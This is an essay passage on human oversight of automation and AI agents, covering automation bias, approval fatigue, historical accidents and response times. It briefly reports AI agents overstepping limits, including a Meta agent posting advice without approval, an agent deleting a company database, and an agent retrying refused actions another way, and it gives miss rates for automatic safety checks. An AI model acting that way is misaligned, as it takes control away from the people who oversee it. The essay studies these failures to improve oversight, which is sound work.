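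Recent trials with language models have found smaller but still substantial effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9%, while those offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Because only half of the cases had planted errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the overall difference.

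In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the system's help, they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. When the AI system was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI system, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one source seemed to support it.

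Citations are supposed to make an AI system's answers easier to check, and in this study they usually pointed doctors toward the right conclusion. But a doctor may mistake a relevant-looking source for confirmation. The numbers are small, and the doctors' own ratings determined which answers counted as supported, so the study doesn't prove that the sources changed the doctors' minds.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 560 include every assessment in which the AI was right, so the 7% is not directly comparable to the dermatology study's 35%, which covers only the cases in which the doctor was right and the AI was wrong. Calculated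 the same way as the 7%, the dermatology rate is 3% (23 of 736). A hospital that wants to know how many patients the bias harms needs the rate across all assessments, but the 35% is more relevant to a supervisor whose job is to catch the AI's errors.

These experiments used older language models or simulated advice. Newer models make fewer errors on questions like these, which helps patients. But Wolfe's results suggest that doctors may miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

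### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's prediction about lost practice has some support from medicine. In August 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI. Before it arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

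The study was not randomised, so the patients before and after may have differed, and the doctors may have been busier. The detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than the original rate without it. If the AI helps, as randomised trials have generally found, something besides lost skill may have lowered the rates. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. A loss of attention seems at least as likely, because a doctor used to a computer marking growths on the screen may search less actively when it is off.

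Pilots have a similar problem with flying by hand, which became important in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

### The Uber crash and the Patriot shootings

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own system was driving. The operator in the driver's seat was looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash.

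The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for not doing enough to prevent what it called automation complacency. Uber had recently gone from two operators in each car to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at them. Watching a phone while supervising a test car is a violation, and many operators would not have done it. But Uber could expect that some would get bored and look away, and a second operator or regular review of the recordings might have caught this.

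The operator in the Uber crash failed to notice a danger, but operators can also act on false alarms, as American Patriot missile crews did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both of its crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing its pilot. A British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile. The Tornado's identification signal had probably also failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

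Crews were trained this way because a real missile could have killed them and the people they were defending, and a minute left little time to look for other evidence. But real missiles were rare compared with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles in a campaign with 41,000 coalition flights. With about 4,500 friendly flights for every missile, even a system that seldom misidentified an aircraft could produce a fatal false alarm.

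### Stanislav Petrov

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, observes that people who argue for keeping a human in control of weapons often have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

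Petrov had more to go on than the Patriot crew. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He knew the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it, and the Soviet ground radars, which worked independently, showed no missiles. He later said he had not been certain. His case shows that a supervisor can overrule a machine even under extreme pressure, but it doesn't show how often supervisors will. He is famous because he was right, but an officer who dismissed every warning would have made the same decision that night.

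His case suggests that a supervisor needs an idea of what a real event would look like, some knowledge of the machine's weaknesses, and evidence that doesn't come from the machine. The Patriot crew had little independent evidence about the Tornado, because the aircraft's radar track came from the same system that misclassified it.

### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, originally asked users to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because if one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do read some of what they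 are asked to approve. However, they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous.

The company's experiment is better evidence. The company paid 1,053 testers to use the agent for coding tasks, and replaced one approval request in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

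Anthropic sells the agent and wanted to justify replacing manual approval with the automatic check. The testers also had nothing of their own to damage in the test environment, so they probably took less care than a programmer would with her own company's database. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to low stakes, since the stakes were low throughout the session. It fits approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many requests stop reading them.

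Data from real projects suggest the same thing but are less clear. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents on public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human programmers' code declined over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents received updates in that period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. If that code improved, it was reasonable to approve more of it with fewer comments.

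A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of permission requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example showing a script's name but not what the script would do. People who lose files are more likely to write a report, so these numbers don't measure how often such damage happens.

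Approval fatigue predates AI agents. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, often stopped with an unexplained error message, and the operator could press P to continue. The engineer Mikey Dickerson writes in a Military Times opinion article that operators got used to doing this many times a day. The machine's software faults caused six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, the operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

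### Acting on an agent's advice

An agent can also cause harm through a person who follows its advice. Futurism, citing The Information and The Verge, describes an incident at Meta in March 2026. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer gave the question to an AI agent, which posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the answer, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said nobody had mishandled user data.

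A Meta spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question, that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that the engineer who acted on it could have avoided the problem by knowing better or doing "other checks". This account is accurate but incomplete, because it describes a commission error without explaining it. Labeling the answer as a bot's warns the reader to be careful but doesn't give her an easy way to check the advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors if doing so took extra effort. The agent had also posted the answer without approval, so the incident involved a failure of control over the agent as well as misplaced trust.

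In September 2026, CNN reported a more dangerous case, which Ynetnews recounts in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and found the error.

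CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and Ynetnews says that the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The network could not find out what the ship was carrying. If the account is correct, the formatting may have done as much damage as the original error. An officer may doubt a chatbot's answer in a chat window, but the same claim in an official report looks as if analysts have already checked it. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. She thought AI made it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

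Someone checked the report before the boarding, so human review did work, but the check came late and apparently not because any rule required it. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to officials, the US government has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

### The cost of reviewing every action

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. Human reviewers spend 30 seconds checking each action before it runs, and they miss 30% of the harmful ones. The reviews take about 83 hours a day, so the company needs at least ten full-time reviewers. Each day they catch seven of the ten harmful actions and let three through.

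The 30% miss rate is optimistic. It matches the rate in Wolfe's experiment when one image in 100 had a target, but here only one action in 1,000 is harmful. If the reviewers caught only 13.6% of the harmful actions, like Anthropic's testers, they would let through eight or nine of the ten.

Having two people review every action would double the review time to about 167 hours. If their errors were independent, less than one harmful action a day would get through (10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9). Under the high level of dependence that reactor analysts use, the second reviewer would miss 65% of what the first one missed, and about two would get through. The experiment with two-person crews suggests that more than two could get through if both people rely on the same automated aid.

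### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

The company could use an automatic check to select which actions people review. Anthropic tested an early version of its own check on real actions by its employees' agents. The check wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. In the example above, a check with those error rates would flag about 40 harmless actions a day and about eight of the ten harmful ones. The reviewers could spend ten minutes on each and finish in eight hours instead of 83. Harmful actions would also no longer be rare, making up about one in six of those the reviewers saw.

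The check would still let through 1.7 harmful actions a day unreviewed. To do better overall than the original ten reviewers, the remaining reviewer would have to miss fewer than about 16% of the harmful actions it flags. This seems achievable with 20 times as long to examine each action, but it is not certain. The check's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

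Anthropic found that in most of the dangerous actions the check missed, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The company advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this only helps if they review carefully. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16.

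A company can also ask people to approve a plan instead of every step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the ways to reduce fatigue. The high rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people give them more attention. But approving a plan doesn't cover the details of later commands, so the agent also needs limits on what it can do while carrying it out.

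The requests that remain should be easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that most products show only the raw command on a single line. A description of its effect, such as "This will delete the live database and its backups", would be more useful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, recommends showing whether an action can be undone. One practitioner in the study refused several requests, but the agent kept trying another way, so the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

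### Planted errors

A supervisor can insert harmless test errors among the real outputs and see whether reviewers catch them. In the example above, reviewing 20 test errors a day would take ten minutes. After ten days, the company would know its reviewers' miss rate to within about six percentage points. It could not calculate this rate from real errors, because it never learns about many of the ones reviewers miss.

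It is less clear whether planted errors also improve performance. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and his colleagues tried to stop people from missing rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was occasionally showing people short bursts of images in which targets were common and telling them whether they had answered correctly. People then found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that readers did not detect more cancers when test images were inserted than when two people read each mammogram.

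Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail artificially, since operators would stop trusting it. A company that plants bad commands to test its reviewers can reduce this problem by telling them about each test right afterwards, so that they don't blame the agent. But reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. A planted command that deletes everything is easy to spot, so catching it is weak evidence that a reviewer would notice one that copies a customer file to the wrong folder.

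### Judging before seeing the output

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that found people rely less on an AI system's advice if they have to make their own decision first. Explanations of the AI's advice can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

People who decide before seeing an AI's answer can still be misled by it. The dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues recorded their own answer first, but still gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the wrong answer. The pathologists had also made an initial estimate. Because both groups recorded their initial judgements, researchers could see when the AI changed them for the worse. A hospital could also record doctors' initial judgements and send every disagreement with the AI to another doctor who has seen neither answer.

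This takes time, since the person has to do the job the AI was supposed to do for her. It makes more sense for a few important decisions than for 10,000 routine ones. For example, a second analyst could have identified the Chinese ship's cargo from the original documents without seeing the chatbot's conclusion. An engineer can use a quicker version with an agent. Before it starts, she writes down which files and accounts the task should involve, and a program alerts her if the agent goes beyond them.

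### Practice without the machine

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn quick and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

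A hospital could likewise have its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI. Those patients might lose some benefit, and the Polish study does not show how many unaided examinations a doctor needs to stay in practice. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid the risk to patients, but it would only train doctors to recognise growths, not to move the camera to find them.

An engineer who supervises AI agents could do some jobs from start to finish herself. The company would get less work done, and an agent might have done those jobs better. But an experienced engineer already has the skills to judge an agent's work, at least for now, and the practice would help her keep them. A new colleague who has only ever approved the agent's actions is in the position of Bainbridge's later operators, and the practice would mainly help him acquire those skills.

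## Taking control when the system fails

When an automated system fails, the operator has to work out what is happening and act before serious harm occurs. The crew at Three Mile Island had about two hours to do this, while the AI agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds. Extra time helps only if people use it to question their first explanation, which is hard under pressure.

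### What pressure does to judgement

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that people attend to fewer things as they become more aroused, for example by fear. Some narrowing is useful because it removes distractions, but with more arousal people begin to miss things that matter. A driver braking for a pedestrian may fail to notice a cyclist as well as the radio.

Many experiments have since found that people under stress are worse at noticing signals at the edge of a task and can keep less in mind. Why this happens is more disputed. "Arousal" covers fear, loud noise and excitement, which have different effects, and attention may go to whatever seems most threatening instead of simply narrowing. The popular claim that performance peaks at a moderate level of stress goes back to a 1908 experiment on mice. This claim is hard to test because almost any result fits some part of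 the curve.

People also fixate on their first explanation. In 1984 David Woods reported on 23 experienced reactor crews in simulated emergencies. The crews caught about half of their own slips, but they recognized a wrong diagnosis only when someone new to the situation pointed it out.

Judith Orasanu, a NASA psychologist, and her colleagues found that most of the crews' tactical errors in a set of 37 American airline accidents involved continuing as planned despite signs that they should stop. Because the set included only accidents, we can't tell from it how often crews continue despite such signs and land safely. Continuing with a plan is usually right, which is one reason crews find it hard to stop.

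In 1981 the management researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that threatened people and organisations use less information, concentrate authority at the top and fall back on familiar responses. They thought this would help with a familiar threat but do harm with a new one. The evidence for this is stronger for individuals than for organisations, since some companies in trouble take more risks and try new things.

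Relying on familiar responses can work well. In the 1980s Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about their decisions at fires. They rarely compared options. Usually they recognised the type of fire, thought of one response, briefly imagined how it would go and carried it out. The commanders were describing these decisions from memory, which may have made them seem more orderly than they were. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of intuition, agreed that quick judgements deserve trust when a situation has regular patterns and the person has had the chance to learn them. Few supervisors of AI agents have seen enough failures to learn any such patterns.

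### Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Without it, the generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's cooling water got hotter and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let steam out. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel kept producing heat. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape.

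The operators thought the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Meanwhile, emergency pumps had started in order to supply the steam generators, but closed valves blocked their pipes. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights for these valves, and the operators missed the other. Nobody opened the valves for eight minutes, and the delay did little damage but added to the confusion.

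Two minutes into the accident, two other pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute to the reactor. About two and a half minutes later, the operators shut one of them off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. They were watching the water level rise in a tank connected to the reactor. Their training had taught them not to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. But steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank, and no instrument showed directly how much water covered the core.

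More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave them no useful information.

The crew had other evidence of a leak but found an explanation for much of it. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the relief valve's drain pipe meant the valve was open. The pipe reached 285°F. It was normally close to 200°F because a valve leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat was left over from when the relief valve had briefly opened. Shortly after 5 a.m., the main cooling pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with the water. To protect them, the operators turned off two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, ending the forced flow of water through the core.

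At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer recalled asking about that valve in a conference call. One operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try. If either newcomer prompted the decision, it fits Woods's finding about fresh eyes. The operators did not restore the full flow of water for almost another hour, and about half of the core eventually melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material.

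In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of water, an average of 320 a minute. Before the operators intervened, the automatic pumps had been adding water about three times as fast. The crew therefore overruled an automatic system that was working correctly, which is the opposite of automation bias. Time pressure may help explain why they did so within minutes, but not why they didn't reverse the decision over the next two hours. The President's Commission blamed poor training, which explains the initial decision well. Fixation seems to better explain how the crew interpreted the hot pipe.

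### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test on 26 April 1986. The engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that had lost its steam could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they planned to run the test at about 30% of full power and to disconnect the emergency cooling system beforehand.

The operators disconnected the emergency cooling at 2 p.m. on 25 April. The regional grid controller then asked the plant to keep supplying electricity, so they postponed the test until the night shift. The emergency cooling stayed off until the accident, roughly 11 hours after it was disconnected.

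Soon after midnight, the reactor's thermal power fell to 30 megawatts, about 1% of its maximum. The test required at least 700. After a reactor's power is cut, it accumulates xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and so holds back the chain reaction. The operators withdrew most of the control rods to compensate, but could reach only 200 megawatts. James Reason attributes the fall in power to a slip. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, says there may have been no operator error, because a Soviet commission could not establish the cause.

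The reactor was now unstable. Water absorbs neutrons and steam absorbs far fewer, so when more of the cooling water boiled, the power rose, which boiled more water. Other effects outweighed this feedback in normal operation, but they no longer did with most of the rods out and the power so low.

The test began at 1:23 a.m. The turbine slowed, the pumps it was powering slowed with it, and more water boiled. Just over half a minute later, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent all the rods into the core. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons and, below it, a length of graphite, which does not absorb them well. There were 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. As the rods started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core, and the power there rose. The reactor exploded in less than the 18 seconds the rods needed to go all the way in.

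The IAEA's advisers thought the shutdown had probably been decisive, but could not be certain what started the power surge. The explosion killed two workers, and the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* reports that 28 more people died of acute radiation sickness within weeks.

### The two reports on Chernobyl

The advisers, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), had first described the accident in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). They prepared it with Soviet experts, who blamed the operators for breaking a series of rules and did not tell the meeting about the flaw in the rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Western nuclear industry endorsed this account while trying to assure the public that such an accident could not happen in the West. INSAG's second report, in 1992,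 re-examined the charges against the operators one by one.

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No rule forbade it, although one should have |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling in breach of procedure | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
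| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam separators | It was still working at a lower setting |
| They left too few control rods in the core | True, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

The last charge is the most serious, but the operators probably didn't know how far below the limit they were. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the figure, and it became unreliable during the test. They also thought the limit was meant to help them keep the power even across the core. Nobody had taught them that the reactor could run out of control with too few rods inserted.

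INSAG still considered the operators' conduct poor. When they couldn't reach 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping to think. This looks like sticking to a plan, since they had already waited all day and might not have had another chance until the next planned shutdown. But if they didn't know the reactor's state was dangerous, they had little reason to abandon the test because of it.

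The 1992 report gave more weight to the reactor's design and to what INSAG called safety culture, the attitudes and practices that make safety a priority for everyone from operators to regulators. The evidence about the design is stronger because the flaw in the rods is specific and explains why pressing the shutdown button could make matters worse, while almost any failure can count as a lack of safety culture. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, rejected parts of the second report too. He told Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG was wrong about where in the core the water had begun to boil. He had a strong interest in blaming the reactor because a Soviet court had convicted him over the accident, but that doesn't settle whether he was right about the boiling.

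### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2 a.m., and two co-pilots took over. Ten minutes later, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The co-pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
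| 11 | The other co-pilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 46 | A continuous stall warning begins, and the co-pilot flying adds power and keeps pulling up |
| 97 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 263 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the ocean, killing everyone on board |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, lists among the causes the control inputs that destabilised the flight and the crew's failure to connect the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for them. The engines were working and the aircraft had been flying level. Small corrections to keep the wings level, with the nose and power left much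 as they were, would probably have been enough until the readings returned.

The cockpit made the problem hard to diagnose. The BEA found that the messages on the screen showed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but not the faulty speed measurements that caused them. One co-pilot spent several seconds reading these messages aloud in no clear order. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to treat as valid. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose back up.

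It was also unclear who was in charge. The captain had implicitly left command to the pilot flying, who had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, while his colleague had 4,479. At one point the more experienced pilot took the controls without announcing it, and the other took them back almost at once.

The BEA studied earlier flights on which the airspeed readings had failed. Those crews had often not applied the procedure either, and had tended to think a stall warning was false. They avoided an accident because their aircraft stayed close to their normal flight path. The investigators therefore expected that other crews might also fail to react to the first, brief warning.

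The crew had more than four minutes before impact, but the BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time the captain returned. The crew therefore had about a minute and a half in which to recover, and they did not agree on what was wrong in that time.

### US Airways 1549

In January of the same year, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost almost all power in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took the controls and started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before his first officer reached that step on the checklist. He considered two airports, decided he could not safely reach either, and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the collision. All 155 people on board survived.

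The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, completed only about a third of the checklist for a double engine failure, which was written for crews at high altitude with plenty of time. In simulations for the US National Transportation Safety Board, pilots who turned back immediately sometimes reached a runway. One pilot who first waited 35 seconds, to allow for recognising the problem and choosing a response, crashed. The board concluded that landing on the river had been the best choice.

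The New York crew had a much clearer problem than the Air France crew, though the two flights are often used to contrast a good crew with a bad one. The New York crew saw the birds, heard the impacts and felt the engines lose power, so they diagnosed the problem in seconds. The generator kept the electricity on, which helped preserve the flight computers' protection against a stall. The Air France crew had lost that protection. The New York crew were also lucky to have daylight, calm water and ferries nearby. Their training and experience still mattered, because they divided the work clearly and did not keep trying to reach a runway.

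### Hawaii's false missile alert

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency held a drill during a shift change. The recorded message that opened the drill departed from the agency's script by including the words "This is not a drill". An employee then sent a live alert of an incoming ballistic missile to phones and broadcasters across the state. Next TV's *FCC* reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) at first could not tell whether he had misunderstood the drill or sent the alert by accident. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards* quotes the FCC's later finding that he believed the threat was real.

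Staff realised within minutes that the alert was false. But Inside Towers' *Lessons Learned Over Hawaii’s False Missile Alert* reports that the agency took 13 minutes to say so on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction through the same system as the alert. A missile from North Korea would have arrived in about half of those 38 minutes. The agency had no plan for a false alarm, so its staff had to write a correction and work out whether they needed federal approval.

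According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018), reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. There is some reason to make a correction hard to send, because cancelling a genuine warning could lead to many deaths. But staff can write the text and decide who may approve it months in advance, so that they only have to check the facts on the day.

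### The time budget

In each of these cases, the operators could prevent serious harm only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + action < time until serious harm.

The response failed at a different point in each case. At Three Mile Island, the crew knew within seconds that something was wrong but took over two hours to diagnose the leak. In Hawaii, staff diagnosed the problem quickly but were slow to decide and act. At Chernobyl, once the power was surging, the rods moved too slowly for any decision to help.

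A company shouldn't rely on average response times to check whether its operators can take control in time. Suppose a failure causes serious harm after 90 seconds and operators take 80 seconds on average to respond. If half of them take 40 seconds and the other half take 120, half of the responses are too late even though the average is under 90 seconds.

The harm an AI agent does often grows by the second. Suppose an agent begins sending 500 customer records a second to an outside server. A monitoring program detects this after 10 seconds. The operator then needs 50 seconds to understand the alert, 20 to decide what to do and 10 to cut off the agent's access. In those 90 seconds, the agent sends 45,000 records. Training that halved the time she takes to understand the alert would reduce the loss to 32,500, while limiting the agent to 50 records a second would reduce it to 4,500. If a program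 paused every transfer after 1,000 records, the loss would be 1,000 and she could take as long as she needed to investigate, but some legitimate transfers would have to wait for her.

Even 45 minutes was too little time for Knight Capital's staff to intervene successfully. A single destructive command, like the one at PocketOS, may leave no time at all. In that case, a person can help only by approving the command beforehand or undoing it afterwards.

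Stopping an agent can also take longer than expected. Revoking its access may not end a job it has already started on another machine, and interrupting a database update may leave the records in a worse state than finishing it or never starting it. As with the reactor at Chernobyl, an agent's emergency stop needs testing in the abnormal conditions in which someone would use it.

### Simulators and crew training

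Simulators let people practise emergencies safely, but the practice may not prepare them for unexpected ones. The BEA found that the Air France co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots handled emergencies well when these came as they did in training, but responded more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

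Varying the training seems to help. In a 2018 Dutch study, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained one group of pilots on faults in a predictable order and another on changing, unexpected scenarios. The second group did better in a later test that included a surprise. The study had only 20 pilots, and a simulator cannot reproduce the fear of dying. A company could still apply the lesson cheaply by running drills on a copy of its systems without telling the supervisors what will go wrong, or when.

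Crew resource management trains crews to share work, speak up and use everyone's knowledge. Airlines developed it after accidents such as the 1978 crash of United Airlines Flight 173, which ran out of fuel because its captain was absorbed in a landing-gear problem, although his crew had mentioned how little fuel was left. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of this training. Participants generally liked it, learned from it and often worked together better in simulators. The studies could not establish whether it prevented accidents, which are so rare that even a substantial benefit would be hard to detect.

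Training also has to match the team that will face the emergency. According to the BEA, Air France did not specifically prepare co-pilots to act as relief captain. A company running AI agents at night should likewise decide in advance who will stop an agent and who will investigate, and let the person on duty stop it without waiting for a manager.

### Alarms and automatic safe states

Alarm floods continued after Three Mile Island. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. Britain's workplace safety regulator found that many of them were of little use. Designers can group alarms with a common cause and put the most urgent ones first, but suppressing alarms is also risky. The Air France stall warning stopped when the stall was at its worst, because the computer had rejected the readings the warning needed.

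The indicator light at Three Mile Island suggests a simpler rule, that a display should show the state of the equipment and not the command sent to it. An operator who presses "stop" on an AI agent should not see "stopped" until a separate check confirms that none of the agent's jobs is still running.

A system can also put itself in a safe state without waiting for the operator. INSAG objected to the Chernobyl reactor partly because its safety depended on quick action by the staff. Soviet engineers later told the group that they had sped up the shutdown system, displayed the control-rod figure in the control room and required two keys to bypass emergency protection.

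The F-16 fighter provides some of the best evidence that automatic intervention can work. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted many F-16s with a system that takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It pulls the aircraft up, then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out. On the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, software that could act on one faulty sensor helped cause two crashes. Automatic action makes most sense where the danger is clear, the sensors are reliable and a false alarm does little harm.

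Switching off an aircraft in flight doesn't make it safe, and a reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. Many AI agents are easier to make safe. Pausing a coding agent, for example, usually just leaves work unfinished. But when an agent controls a power grid or schedules ambulances, someone has to take over the work as soon as it stops.

### Rehearsing manual fallback

In December 2015, hackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. A more automated grid with fewer field staff might have taken longer to recover.

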